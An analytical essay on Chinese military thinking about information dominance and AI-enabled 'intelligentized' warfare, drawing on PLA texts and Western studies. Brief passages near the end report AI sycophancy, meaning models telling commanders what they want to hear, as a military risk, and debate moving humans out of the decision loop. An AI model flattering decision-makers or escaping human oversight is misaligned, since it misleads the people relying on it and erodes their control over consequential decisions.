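# Information Dominance in Chinese Military Thought and Expectations of AI Warfare

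## How the Chinese military describes its modernization, and how outsiders study it

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed force of the Chinese Communist Party. Since the early 1990s, its leaders have prepared for wars decided by advanced technology and, increasingly, by information. PLA writers call control over information in a conflict *zhi xinxi quan* (制信息权), usually translated as "information dominance". They expect artificial intelligence (AI) to make this control more important, because a commander with good software could understand a battle and choose a response faster than the opponent.

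The PLA has never tried these ideas in war. It last fought a war in 1979, against Vietnam, and has since learned about modern combat by watching other countries fight. Cheng's testimony to a US congressional commission, *PLA Perspectives on Network Warfare in "Informationized Local Wars"* (2022), lists the wars the PLA has followed: the American campaigns in the Gulf, Afghanistan and Iraq, NATO's in the Balkans, and Russia's in Georgia and Syria. The PLA now studies the war in Ukraine too. It was already investing heavily in AI-enabled drones and swarms before that war, according to *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a report from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington.

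### A Party army and the lessons of the Gulf War

Fravel (2018), in *Shifts in Warfare and Party Unity*, a study of Chinese strategy since 1949, describes the PLA as a "party-army". It answers to the Party, its top officers hold senior Party posts, and political commissars in its units monitor loyalty. Xi Jinping, the Party's leader, chairs the Central Military Commission (CMC), the Party body that commands the PLA. Party discipline extends to the most senior officers. In January 2026, the defense ministry announced investigations of the PLA's top general, Zhang Youxia, and the chief of its Joint Staff Department, Liu Zhenli, according to INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University.

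According to Fravel, this arrangement can still give officers considerable freedom. Party leaders let senior officers draft military strategy when the leaders agree among themselves. The officers then push for a new strategy if a foreign war shows that fighting has changed, but strategy stalls if the Party leaders are divided.

China's response to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, fits both halves of the argument. Within days of the war's end, the CMC ordered a PLA-wide study of it. The officers concluded that high technology was becoming decisive, that China would probably face this kind of war, and that the PLA was badly unprepared for it. Jiang Zemin, then the CMC's chairman, admitted in June 1991 that China did "lag far behind in weapons and equipment". But no new strategy followed for more than eighteen months. Fravel attributes the delay to the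 split that the 1989 Tiananmen protests and massacre had opened in the leadership. Deng Xiaoping's reformers prevailed in 1992, a new CMC took office that October, and it had a new strategy by January 13, 1993.

### Mechanization, informatization, intelligentization

Chinese military writings divide modernization into three stages: mechanization (机械化), informatization (信息化) and intelligentization (智能化). *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes these stages as successive but often overlapping. All three words end in *hua* (化), which, much like the English "-ization", turns a noun or an adjective into a process of change. *Jixie* is machinery, *xinxi* is information and *zhineng* is intelligence, so the terms mean roughly making the force run on machines, then on information, then on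 machine intelligence.

English translations of these terms vary. Some translators write "informationized" where others write "informatized", and Cheng translates the name of the third stage as "intelligence-ization". Fravel finds "informationization" awkward and suggests "the application of information technology" as a more literal translation of *xinxihua*.

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, defines three stages of modernization. Mechanization means modernizing weapons on a large scale until they match those of other major militaries in number and quality. Informatization means connecting those weapons and drawing digital data from them. Intelligentization means using AI to manage the data, automate weapons and speed up decisions. The PLA needs this third stage because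 success in the first two creates a large modern force that produces more data than people can handle.

In an artillery unit, for example, mechanization provides self-propelled guns. Informatization puts the guns on a network with the drones that find their targets. Intelligentization adds software that matches guns to targets and proposes a firing plan to the commander.

Because *hua* names a process, a force can be partway through all three at once, and the PLA's plans assume that it will be. China's 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, told the military to accelerate the "integrated development" of the three. The stages also depend on one another, since software that assigns targets is of little use to a unit whose drones and guns cannot exchange data.

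### How the official wording changed

The strategy of January 1993 was a "strategic guideline" (战略方针), the closest thing China has to a national military strategy. The CMC issues such guidelines, which shape doctrine, organization and training. Fravel identifies four components: the main opponent, the region that matters most, the kind of war to prepare for, and the general principles for using force. Most of the slogans that outsiders track come from the third.

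The PLA's 1993 guideline was to prepare for local wars "under modern especially high-technology conditions". Local wars are limited in area and aims, unlike a total war or an invasion of China. The next version narrowed the focus from high technology to information technology, using the phrase "local wars under informationized conditions". Some accounts date this change to 2002, but Fravel and Cheng date it to 2004, and Fravel places the decision at an enlarged CMC meeting that June. In December 2000, before either date, Jiang had already called informatization the main feature of high-technology war. Fravel treats the change as a refinement of the 1993 strategy, prompted by the wars in Kosovo and Iraq.

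A defense white paper of May 2015 shortened the phrase to "informationized local wars". The change is small in Chinese, but it meant that information, previously an important condition of war, now had the "leading role". Cheng dates this guideline to 2015, while Fravel says it was adopted in the summer of 2014. Fravel also doubts that any new development in warfare prompted it. He thinks the CMC changed the wording mainly to justify the sweeping reorganization of the PLA that it announced in November 2015.

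At the 2017 Party Congress, Xi told the PLA to complete basic mechanization and make progress on informatization by 2020. Bresnick recounts that he also urged it to speed up intelligentization, which then became a goal for building the force. The CMC adopted another guideline in 2019, for what Xi calls the "new era". Wuthnow and Fravel (2022), in *China's Military Strategy for a 'New Era'*, compared the terms in Chinese sources before and after, and concluded that the new guideline largely relabelled the one from 2014. On the evidence they could find, adopting intelligentization as a goal did not come with any major change in the official strategy for fighting.

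Xi returned to the subject on July 30, 2026, at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership group. He called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and further work on the network information system, in order to "gradually establish an intelligent military system", according to *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. Nine years after the 2017 speech, he was still describing a system the PLA had yet to build. He also pressed the PLA to meet its goals for 2027, the centenary of its founding, and insisted on the Party's absolute leadership over the armed forces.

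### The OODA loop

Chinese writers often use an American idea, the OODA loop, to explain what AI is for. John Boyd, a US Air Force officer, described combat as a repeating cycle in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. Orienting means interpreting the observations.

Suppose an enemy destroyer is sailing at 30 knots. A drone spots it. Analysts compare the image with other reports and judge that the ship is hostile and heading for a strait. The commander of a missile battery decides to attack, and the battery fires. The cycle then restarts with another look from the drone. The ship can move up to 20 nautical miles if forty minutes pass between the sighting and the launch, but no more than two if the delay is four minutes.

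PLA writers expect AI to shrink that interval. Wang and colleagues quote Major General Zeng Haiqing, of the Henan Provincial Military District, on combat systems that "can see, understand, learn, and think" and so shorten the loop. *把握作战体系智能化演进特征* ("Grasping how combat systems evolve toward intelligentization"), published in November 2026 on the PLA Daily's website, China Military Online, argues in more detail that informatization solved the problem of collecting data in real time, and that the bottleneck is now the people who process it by hand. The destroyer calculation supports the case for speed only if the analysts, or the software replacing them, have identified the ship correctly.

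### What counts as evidence

The PLA has published no official concept of intelligentized warfare. Bresnick noted this in 2024 and called the definitions of both informatization and intelligentization "purposefully vague". Xinhua's report of the 2026 speech also did not describe what an intelligent military system would contain. Outside analysts therefore piece the concept together from Chinese texts that vary widely in authority.

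Official documents carry the most weight. Wuthnow and Fravel reserve the word "authoritative" for sources that speak for the PLA or the Party, such as white papers, Party documents and the statements of defense spokespersons. The guidelines would rank first, but China has never openly published their content when they change. Outsiders learn of them from hints and later confirmations. For example, MIT Security Studies Program's *China's New Military Strategy* notes that the 2004 guideline appeared in a white paper that December. The joint operations doctrine that the PLA issued for trial use in November 2020 is not public either, so Cheng relied on a spokesman's remarks and discussion in the Chinese press to describe it. Fravel could reconstruct the 1993 decision in detail because generals later published memoirs and collected papers. He found far less on the 2004 and 2014 decisions and offers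 only a cursory explanation of them.

The PLA's dictionary of military terms also belongs near the top. Both Fravel and Cheng take definitions from its 2011 edition. The dictionary is very useful for establishing what these loose terms officially mean across the force, but it is not evidence that the PLA can do what they describe. The 2011 edition also came out six years before Xi's call to speed up intelligentization.

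Teaching texts from the military academies carry less authority. The best known is *The Science of Military Strategy*, which the PLA's National Defense University and Academy of Military Science have each published in separate editions. Wuthnow and Fravel call work from such institutions "authoritative but not definitive", because its authors probably know what the guidelines contain but do not issue them. These books are good evidence of what the PLA teaches its officers but weaker evidence of what the CMC has adopted, since a textbook can include ideas that are not yet policy or that planners have dropped.

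The PLA Daily is the military's flagship newspaper and a main channel for addressing the whole force. Wang and colleagues found that from January 2024 to July 2025 it ran one or two articles a month on using AI to strengthen "kill chains", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The writers came from combat brigades as well as research institutes. Publication there implies that an idea is politically acceptable, but a signed article is not an order, and foreign readers can easily overstate its importance. In February 2026 The Washington Times (2026) called a PLA Daily article on air warfare an "internal Chinese military report", although it also said the newspaper had published the article the previous September. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, which translated the article, more accurately described it as having "the imprimatur of orthodoxy".

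The PLA Daily is often most informative when it criticizes the military. In *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* ("Striving to be first on the intelligentization track"), a commentary of November 2026, Zhang Xicheng (2026) urges the PLA to race its rivals to intelligentization, but complains that some units with new equipment still plan by old habits and use intelligent platforms as if fighting a mechanized war. Nearly two months earlier, the newspaper's *军规先于算法* (2026) ("Military rules before algorithms") cautioned that intelligentized war was only beginning to appear and that a technical lead does not automatically produce fighting power. Such complaints are hard to dismiss as propaganda for foreigners. But Zhang names no unit and gives no numbers, so a reader cannot tell whether the problem affects a few brigades or most of the PLA.

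Articles in Chinese professional journals go into more technical detail but carry less authority. Many of the authors are PLA officers, and others are defense industry engineers or civilian academics. Bresnick argues that they have little reason to mislead foreigners because they write mainly for one another, but he warns that they may not know about the newest systems or be allowed to discuss them. Wang and colleagues add that journal research may not reflect what units actually do.

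Censorship distorts this material because the state can remove publications and authors can leave out whatever might damage their careers. Bresnick accounts for self-censorship by reading recommendations as veiled criticism. When an author proposes that China develop better sensors, Bresnick takes this as a sign that existing ones fall short. The method is sensible, though it will sometimes lead him to mistake routine advice for an admission of weakness.

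Omissions are even harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues found little discussion of escalation or of AI slipping out of human control in publications from 2024 and 2025. But Bresnick found concerns in journals from 2020 to 2022 that AI could start or escalate wars, and the China Military Online article of November 2026 warns that highly autonomous weapons might lower the threshold for conflict. A topic may be missing from a sample because of the years and journals chosen, or because of censorship, so its absence is weak evidence of what officers discuss in private.

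Procurement notices are public requests for proposal (RFPs) that invite companies to bid for a product or a piece of research. They have no doctrinal authority, but they show what some part of the PLA wanted enough to request. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examine thousands of RFPs that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 and treat them as evidence of its priorities and ambitions. An analyst needs other records to learn whether a company delivered a system, whether it worked and whether any unit now uses it. The sample also excludes purchases that the PLA makes in secret.

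## What the PLA means by information dominance

The PLA's 2011 dictionary, as Cheng reports it, defines information dominance as control of information and its flow at a particular time and within a particular space. The PLA's 2007 encyclopedia describes the dominant side as able to collect more information, manage it faster and use it more precisely than its opponent. That side can take the initiative and leave the other reacting to events.

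Unlike either definition, the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* states outright that the opponent must lose the use of its own information. The RAND study *People's Liberation Army Operational Concepts*, by Burke, Gunness and colleagues, quotes the book's requirement to "seize and preserve the freedom and initiative to use information" while depriving the opponent of both.

Suppose two fleets are hunting for each other. One jams the other's radars and satellite links for an hour while its own drones keep transmitting. The jamming fleet has information dominance in that stretch of sea for that hour.

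### The Chinese term

*Zhi* (制) means to control or restrain, *xinxi* (信息) is information, and *quan* (权) is power or authority. The PLA's terms for command of the sea (*zhihaiquan*, 制海权) and command of the air (*zhikongquan*, 制空权) are built the same way, so the term presents information as something to fight for, like the sea and the air.

The comparison with control of the air works only up to a point. An air force that controls the sky can keep enemy aircraft out of it, but two armies can have the same accurate satellite photograph of a port. In practice, control of information has to mean control over the sensors, communications links and computers that handle it.

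The PLA distinguishes information dominance from "information superiority" (*xinxi youshi*, 信息优势), a general lead in information. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *Lectures on Joint Campaign Information Operations* is a translation of a 2009 textbook from the PLA's National Defense University, edited by Yuan Wenxian. The textbook sometimes uses the two terms interchangeably, but its plan depends on the difference. Yuan's team expected China to fight a better-equipped enemy and thought dominance across a whole campaign would be very difficult to achieve, so they told officers to aim for "local information dominance", meaning control in the main direction of attack at the most important times.

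Later work also treats dominance as temporary. Burke and colleagues find that PLA researchers consider episodic dominance more likely in most cases. Cheng (2019), in *Getting to Where the PLA Needs to Be*, reports that dominance is also expected to be episodic in wars between well-matched opponents because modern networks are widespread and resilient.

### Networks, the spectrum, space and minds

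Cheng lists three kinds of control that the PLA considers essential to information dominance. Electronic dominance (制电子权) is control of the electromagnetic spectrum, which radars, radios and missile guidance all use. Network dominance (制网络权) means that one's own networks run smoothly and the opponent's do not. These networks include air defense, command and intelligence networks as well as the internet. Space dominance (制天权) matters because satellites find targets, relay messages and provide weapons with their position.

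The PLA combines the first two in "integrated network-electronic warfare" (网电一体战). Major General Dai Qingmin, whose 2001 book supplies the definition of information operations in Yuan's textbook, was an early advocate. Electronic attack drowns out a signal, while network attack corrupts the information the signal carries. Against an air defense system, for example, a jammer could hide an aircraft from the radar, and malicious code could remove the aircraft's track from the screen at the command post. Cheng notes that the PLA also plans to bomb or shell the physical parts of a network, such as server farms and command posts.

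Information dominance also covers what people believe. The PLA's "three warfares" are public opinion warfare, which seeks support at home and abroad; psychological warfare, which works on the enemy's will to fight; and legal warfare, which uses law to justify China's actions and constrain the opponent's. Cheng considers this political warfare integral to establishing information dominance. Political warfare fits the dictionary definition less well than jamming does, since an army can have excellent data and still lose the will to fight. Yuan's team includes psychological warfare among the methods of information operations but treats electronic and network warfare as the main ones.

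### How American doctrine differs

US doctrine has traditionally treated information as support for forces fighting on land, at sea and in the air. Yuan's team writes that information operations were once commonly seen as a "combat support measure", until new equipment and the wars of the 1990s changed that view. The textbook instead makes control of information a prerequisite for control of the air, sea or land.

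The two countries also organized their forces differently. In 2022, Cheng pointed out that no single American service or command combined space, electronic and computer network warfare. The Space Force and Space Command handled space, Cyber Command handled computer networks, and each service ran its own electronic warfare.

The PLA took much of its thinking about information from the United States, though it gave information a higher rank. The 2006 American manual that Yuan's team quotes already directed information operations at the enemy's decision-making. The team also compares the PLA's "informationized operations" to the American idea of network-centric warfare, and complains that Chinese researchers copy foreign theory.

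### Why information comes first

PLA writers start from the premise that modern forces fight as networks. They distinguish a system (*xitong*, 系统), such as a destroyer, from a system of systems (*tixi*, 体系), such as a fleet with its aircraft, satellites and headquarters. Cheng explains that, in the PLA's view, the contest between systems of systems decides a war, and the flow of information joins their parts.

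A force without its network therefore cannot operate as a coordinated whole. Yuan's team compares it to "a plate of loose sand". The crew of a missile battery that has lost its links, for example, may not know where to aim its missiles.

The next premise is that better information gives a force the initiative. According to Burke and colleagues, Chinese military writers think the speed of command decides battles and that information dominance makes this speed possible. Yuan's team supports the point with American figures for the time from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result: 100 minutes in the Gulf War, 40 in Kosovo, 20 in Afghanistan and 10 in Iraq.

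On this view, a commander should attack the enemy's information systems first. Yuan's team warns that a side that loses information dominance "certainly" loses air dominance, and says sea dominance also depends on information dominance. The team favors attack because a purely defensive side leaves the enemy's sensors and networks working.

PLA theorists base a way of fighting on this reasoning, which Burke and colleagues call "system destruction warfare". It aims to paralyze the enemy's forces by hitting the nodes that hold them together, including leadership, command centers and information hubs. The 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* holds that a side can win this way "without massively annihilating the enemy's vital strengths".

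Some PLA writing makes the order of priority less clear. Jamestown Foundation's *The PLA Reconceptualizes Control of the Air* describes a 2022 PLA Daily article in which Chai calls control of the air the "foundation" of dominance in every domain. Yet Chai also thinks a force must control the electromagnetic and cognitive domains before it can really control the air. Each kind of control therefore helps a force win the other, which is more plausible than a strict sequence. Aircraft need a clear radar picture to survive, and getting one may require bombing the enemy's jammers.

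### An example: the joint firepower strike campaign

The doctrine for a joint firepower strike campaign shows how the PLA would put this into practice. In such a campaign, conventional missile units, aircraft, ships and long-range artillery together hit an enemy's most important targets. Yuan's textbook divides the campaign into preliminary, sustained and follow-up strikes.

Information attack comes before the main bombardment. Reconnaissance units locate the enemy's early-warning radars, command centers, communication hubs and missile defenses, and record their technical characteristics. Jammers on the ground, aircraft and drones then suppress these systems, while network units attack the enemy's computers. Anti-radiation weapons, which home in on radar emissions, target airborne and seaborne early-warning platforms in the main direction of attack. These operations are meant to open a path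 for Chinese missiles and aircraft.

Information and firepower support each other. Missiles destroy radars and communication hubs that jamming can suppress only temporarily, and reconnaissance units check the damage so that commanders can choose the next targets. Missile units also need information. Yuan's team notes that every long-range weapon depends on target locations, weather data and precise measurements of the earth's surface. The PLA would therefore need its own networks to attack an enemy's effectively with missiles.

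### Weak points in the argument

This dependence has grown since 2009. Yuan's team called the information systems of a stronger enemy its "soft rib", and the PLA, being less networked, could expect to gain more than it lost if both sides attacked networks. But the PLA has more to lose as it relies more on shared data. Cheng says the PLA's plans for joint operations require links among all the services and with local and national governments and infrastructure. The textbook warned that the PLA might find its command systems "impossible to defend effectively", and that jammers packed into a small area could interfere with Chinese equipment. These risks don't refute the case for attacking networks, but they give China's opponent the same reason to attack the PLA's.

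The "loose sand" premise is weaker because some forces train to fight with poor communications. Under "mission command", a senior officer sets the aim and junior officers decide how to achieve it, so a unit that loses contact can carry on. The Royal Australian Air Force summarizes a wargame, *The Coming Wave*, in which US forces using mission command and decentralized control could disrupt and outpace Chinese planning. These methods may counter the PLA's approach, but the wargame doesn't prove it because its result depends on its designers' assumptions.

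Real wars suggest that cutting links weakens an army but does not stop it from fighting. Yuan's team cites Yugoslavia's downing of an American F-117 stealth aircraft in 1999 as a success for taking the offensive. But NATO had, in the team's own words, "powerful information superiority" when a surface-to-air missile brought the aircraft down, so a badly informed force was still dangerous. Chinese analysts whose work Cheng describes draw a different but compatible lesson from the same war. Serbian forces suffered relatively few casualties, yet could not affect the outcome once NATO had wrecked their main systems.

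The wars that most impressed the PLA are also poor tests of how much information mattered. The coalitions that fought Iraq had better information, but they also had better aircraft, weapons and training. The two sides in Ukraine are more evenly matched. *China Accelerates Modernization* (2025), a US Army paper, cites the heavy use of electronic warfare and cyberattacks there as evidence of how much information dominance matters, but both armies have kept fighting despite the jamming.

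A more dangerous problem is the pressure to strike first. Yuan's team calls "attack before the enemy does" a basic way to gain an information advantage. If both sides accept that advice, each has reason to fear waiting. Burke and colleagues find that Chinese strategists recognize a tension between seizing the initiative and keeping a war limited. The strategists respond that information dominance is the surest way to control escalation because it allows precise attacks on a few targets.

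An opponent may not see such attacks as limited. Cheng describes a Chinese anti-satellite test in May 2013 that showed China could threaten the orbit where strategic early-warning satellites operate. A government that suddenly lost those satellites could not rule out that a nuclear attack was next. However, Cheng also reports a Chinese view that uncertainty about the effects of large network attacks already deters states of similar ability from launching them. That uncertainty probably restrains leaders in peacetime, but it would restrain them less once they believed war was coming anyway.

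### A hard case: two hours of blindness

Suppose country A jams and hacks country B's sensors and links so thoroughly that B's commanders see almost nothing for two hours. B then recovers and destroys A's satellites. Did A have information dominance?

A had information dominance under the 2011 dictionary's definition, but only for two hours in the area where B was blind. The 2013 wording is stricter because it requires A to "preserve" its freedom to use information as well as seize it. None of the definitions quoted here gives a minimum time.

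In the Chinese writings that Cheng summarizes, the side with dominance after the two hours is the one whose system of systems remains more intact and better connected. If the fighting is near A's coast, A may still have ground radars, drones and fiber-optic cables. It could lose every satellite and still see more than B, whose forces are far from home. In mid-ocean, the same loss might leave A unable to see B's forces at all.

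The value of the two hours depends on the operation. A could use them to fire missiles at B's airfields, check the damage and fire again. But an invasion fleet that needed eight hours to cross a strait would spend six of them in view of an enemy that had recovered. Because the definition is flexible, a commander who loses control of information can always call the earlier success local and temporary. The concept helps planners only if they decide beforehand where they need control and for how long.

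### The Strategic Support Force and its successors

The PLA built an organization around the concept at the end of 2015, when it created the Strategic Support Force. The new force put space, network and electronic warfare units under a single structure, along with Base 311, a political warfare unit. Cheng called it "very much the PLA's Information Warfare Force" and considered the combination truly innovative. In a 2016 interview cited by Burke and colleagues, Rear Admiral Yin Zhuo said the force's main mission was to maintain "local advantages" in space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum, which fits the textbook's goal of local dominance.

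The Strategic Support Force lasted less than nine years. The PLA essentially disbanded it on April 19, 2024, at a ceremony establishing a new Information Support Force, which Xi attended, according to Mulvaney's *The PLA’s New Information Support Force*. The official announcement also listed an Aerospace Force and a Cyberspace Force. All three now come directly under the CMC, according to CSIS's *Force Design for the Twenty-First Century Fight*.

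The PLA did not explain the change. Some analysts suspect that the Strategic Support Force was always a temporary home for space and cyber units while they matured. The PLA still appears interested in information dominance despite the break-up. *New Frontiers in China's Military Organisation* (2025), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, concludes that the PLA designed the three forces to dominate the "strategic commanding heights" of modern war. A China Aerospace Studies Institute report, quoted in The Washington Times (May 2026), describes the restructuring as "explicitly intended" to improve joint operations and informationized warfare.

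The break-up does weaken any claim that information dominance requires a single information force. China now has separate organizations for space and cyberspace, as the United States does, and the PLA is still deciding how to divide the work. The Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Reorganizes Space Information Support and Assurance Mission* describes how responsibility for supplying space-based information is shifting from the Aerospace Force to the Information Support Force. The change should remove bottlenecks in combining data from different sensors. It is incomplete, and the PLA may not intend to transfer the whole mission.

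## Intelligentized warfare and Elsa Kania's reading of it

Controlling information helps a commander only if someone can interpret it in time, and PLA writers expect AI to do much of that work. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), written for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, is an influential early account of this expectation. She pieced it together from Chinese newspapers, journals, government plans and patents.

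### From too much data to faster decisions

Kania's account starts with the surplus of data that informatization created, which AI would process at machine speed. Software could merge radar tracks, satellite images and intercepted signals into one picture, then draft and compare plans. The commander would complete the OODA loop faster than the enemy, who would be left to react. Kania describes the aim as "information superiority and decision-making superiority". Information superiority doesn't guarantee decision-making superiority, since a commander can blind the enemy's radars and still decide slowly or badly.

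Faster decisions also help only while deciding is the slow part. Suppose a missile battery takes 10 minutes to identify a target, 20 to decide and 10 to move and fire. Software that cuts the decision to one minute nearly halves the total, from 40 minutes to 21. Cutting the decision to one second saves only about one more minute, and a quicker launcher would help more. Decision time matters far more in missile defense, where the whole engagement may last a few minutes. Kania notes that air defense and shipborne missile defense already rely heavily on automation.

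### AlphaGo, Deep Green and the "external brain"

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The match did much to convince the PLA that AI could help with command. According to Kania, it led to high-level PLA seminars, and influential strategists took it as proof that machines could handle analysis as complex as war requires. One Chinese commentary likened the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. The CMC's Joint Staff Department, which oversees operations, also cited the match when it called for AI in the joint command system. The department's endorsement is better evidence of official interest than the seminars are.

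PLA researchers also studied Deep Green, a program that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran in the mid-2000s. DARPA wanted software that would generate courses of action, evaluate them and predict the effects of each decision, to "keep the enemy firmly inside our decision cycle". Major General Hu Xiaofeng, who led work on computerized war games at the PLA's National Defense University, examined the program closely. Kania thought the PLA might build something comparable, which was a reasonable guess, although reproducing such a program is much harder than reading about it.

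China also had its own command software, which Liu Zhong's team at the National University of Defense Technology had been working on since 2006, a decade before AlphaGo's victory. The team reportedly finished a new system by December 2015, and some units received it, at least for experiments. Admirers called it an "external brain" (外脑) for commanders. Kania relied on media accounts and found little detail in them about what the software did. The accounts support the claim that some units had a new planning aid, but they don't show how much of it was AI.

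Kania reports that an AI system called CASIA-Prophet 1.0 beat human teams 7 to 1 in a war game at the National Defense University in September 2017. The China Institute of Command and Control sponsored the contest. Whether the system could advise a real commander depends on how closely the game resembled war.

### How far war resembles Go

Go suits a computer unusually well. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and everyone agrees on who won. A program can also practice by playing millions of real games of Go against itself.

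A commander sees only some of the enemy's forces, and a few of those may be decoys. The enemy can use a weapon that nobody expected or attack the software itself. Governments may change their aims halfway through a war, so what counts as victory can change too. The PLA also has no recent battles that a program could learn from. Kania writes that PLA researchers recognized this shortage of data, and she adds that data about an opponent is even harder to get than data about one's own forces.

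Programs can win despite hidden information, as they have against professional poker players. The lack of realistic practice is a harder problem. A simulation can supply as many battles as a program needs, but the program learns what works in the simulation, which may not work in war. If the designers assume that jamming always silences an enemy battery, the program will learn to rely on jamming, and more games will not correct the error. PLA academics use simulations partly because they lack combat experience, which also leaves them with less to check the simulations against.

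The comparison with Go is most convincing for narrow tasks such as matching interceptors to incoming missiles, where the physics is well understood, the goal is clear, and engineers can test the software on a firing range. The comparison is much weaker for judging whether an enemy government will back down. Yet Kania found that the PLA was interested in using AI for command at the operational and even strategic levels, where the comparison has the least support.

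### The battlefield singularity

Some PLA thinkers took the argument about speed further, suggesting that combat could eventually outpace human thought if both sides used AI to decide faster. Kania calls this a battlefield "singularity" (奇点), a term she takes from the Chinese texts. Commanders could no longer approve each action, so they would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they supervise and keep ultimate authority. Machines would do most of the fighting while people planned and commanded.

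Suppose 100 drones attack a ship that has two minutes to respond. An officer who needs ten seconds to approve each shot can approve only twelve. The navy would have to let software fire under general orders or accept that most of the drones will get through. Even a navy that preferred to have an officer approve each shot would face this pressure if its opponent automated first.

Kania forecast from this reasoning that the PLA might be more willing than the US military to take humans out of the loop. American leaders had publicly committed to human control, and Defense Secretary Ashton Carter had said the military would "never" pursue "true autonomy". PLA writers, by contrast, openly discussed removing people from decisions and wrote little about the legal and ethical problems. The PLA's leaders also had doubts about the skill and loyalty of their own personnel. Kania quotes Bob Work, a former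 US deputy defense secretary, who predicted that authoritarian governments "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions".

This forecast goes further than some of its evidence. In the singularity Kania describes, a human stays on the loop and can still intervene, and so still has a part in the decision. At a United Nations conference in December 2016, China had also called for international regulation of fully autonomous weapons. Kania doubted that this diplomatic position would bind the PLA, given its habit of using law as a weapon. But she also thought a rapid move to full autonomy was unlikely, because PLA experts saw advantages in combining human and machine intelligence.

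### Kania's caveats and what came later

PLA commanders tend to keep decisions at the top. They even use modern communications to bypass intermediate headquarters and direct small units themselves, a practice known as "skip-echelon command" (越级指挥). Kania saw that this habit could make the PLA either more or less willing to automate command. A general who distrusts subordinates might welcome software that reduces the need for them, but might also refuse to delegate anything to a machine. The Party has its own reason to be cautious about AI. In 2017, the technology company Tencent shut down two chatbots after they appeared to "go rogue" and criticized the Party.

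The culture could produce either result, so it doesn't help much in predicting which one will occur. Kania found no formal PLA strategy for AI and no consensus on removing humans. She described the PLA as being in the early stages of speculation and experimentation, and called her own analysis "necessarily somewhat speculative".

The concept has since become more established. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, finds that the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* treats intelligentized warfare as the dominant form of future conflict, which Mayer calls "a decisive doctrinal turn". It is certainly a change in what the National Defense University teaches, but the PLA had still not issued an official concept four years later. Kania remained careful about the hardware, writing in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020) that weapons advertised as autonomous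 or "intelligentized" had so far built on China's existing strengths in drones and missiles, and that outsiders could not easily judge how advanced they were.

Research on machine command has also continued. Stephen Chen, a journalist at the South China Morning Post, describes a virtual commander at the National Defense University's Joint Operations College that imitates a human commander's experience, personality and flaws. The researchers gave it supreme command in simulated wars involving every branch of the PLA, but they confined it to the laboratory because China forbids AI to lead its armed forces. The project is evidence that the PLA wants to know what a machine could do in full command. It also suggests that the ban constrained at least these researchers in practice.

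According to CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026), a team linked to the National University of Defense Technology built a more recent system, an AI agent that supports decisions at battalion level, and the PLA has reportedly deployed it. The agent reportedly makes decisions 43 percent faster than human commanders. That speed would matter in the missile battery example, but the figure doesn't measure whether the decisions were good.

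### The commander's authority in the PLA Daily

Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, found that the PLA's main newspaper ran 45 articles in 2018 that gave a human commander the final decision on operations using AI, and 153 in 2025. If the PLA were preparing to take humans out of the loop, the newspaper might be expected to prepare officers for that change instead.

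Lim, a political scientist at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, started with more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026. Keyword searches narrowed these to about 57,000 on AI, command or Party control. Lim then searched for combinations of words and nearby phrases, and counted an article if it explicitly gave a human the final decision or responsibility for it, with wording such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop".

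Much of the increase comes from the newspaper's growing coverage of AI. Articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, so the share of these articles affirming the commander's authority went from about 4.7 percent to 6.1 percent. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, while the affirmations grew 3.4-fold. The newspaper has therefore kept affirming human authority as its coverage of AI expanded, but not at a dramatically higher rate.

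The method can also miss context. PLA writers often describe autonomy as a progression from "in the loop" to "on the loop" to "out of the loop", so a search for "in the loop" could pick up an article whose author expects armies to move past that stage. Lim therefore treats the figures as a measure of how often the newspaper uses certain language, not of what officers privately believe. Because the CMC controls the newspaper, Lim reads the pattern as an institutional commitment.

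That commitment is evidence against the idea that the PLA has publicly embraced command without humans. It is weaker evidence about what the PLA would do under attack, when an officer might have two minutes to deal with 100 drones. It is also compatible with the battlefield singularity, because a commander who supervises "on the loop" still has final authority.

A commander's final authority can mean little in practice if software determines what the commander sees. In 2017, Kania asked whether a person is really in the loop when machine learning has processed most of the intelligence behind a decision. In June 2026, the South China Morning Post reported on a PLA Daily article about a related danger, AI "sycophancy", which is the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is plainly wrong. The article's writer called this a "severe threat" to a military that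 increasingly relies on automated systems. A general who expects an easy landing could get an assessment from a sycophantic model that confirms this expectation, and still make the final decision personally.

### The journal articles of August 2026

Two articles in *China Military Science*, a leading Chinese defense journal, show how widely views can differ. Bloomberg reported on them in August 2026, and the Ukrainian news site InternetUA relayed its report. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote that the PLA should collect vast amounts of battlefield data to display the situation in real time. He wanted algorithms to produce the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time.

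Scholars from the same university and the National University of Defense Technology were more cautious in the other article. They proposed strengthening joint human-machine decision-making, with algorithms helping commanders process information and develop plans.

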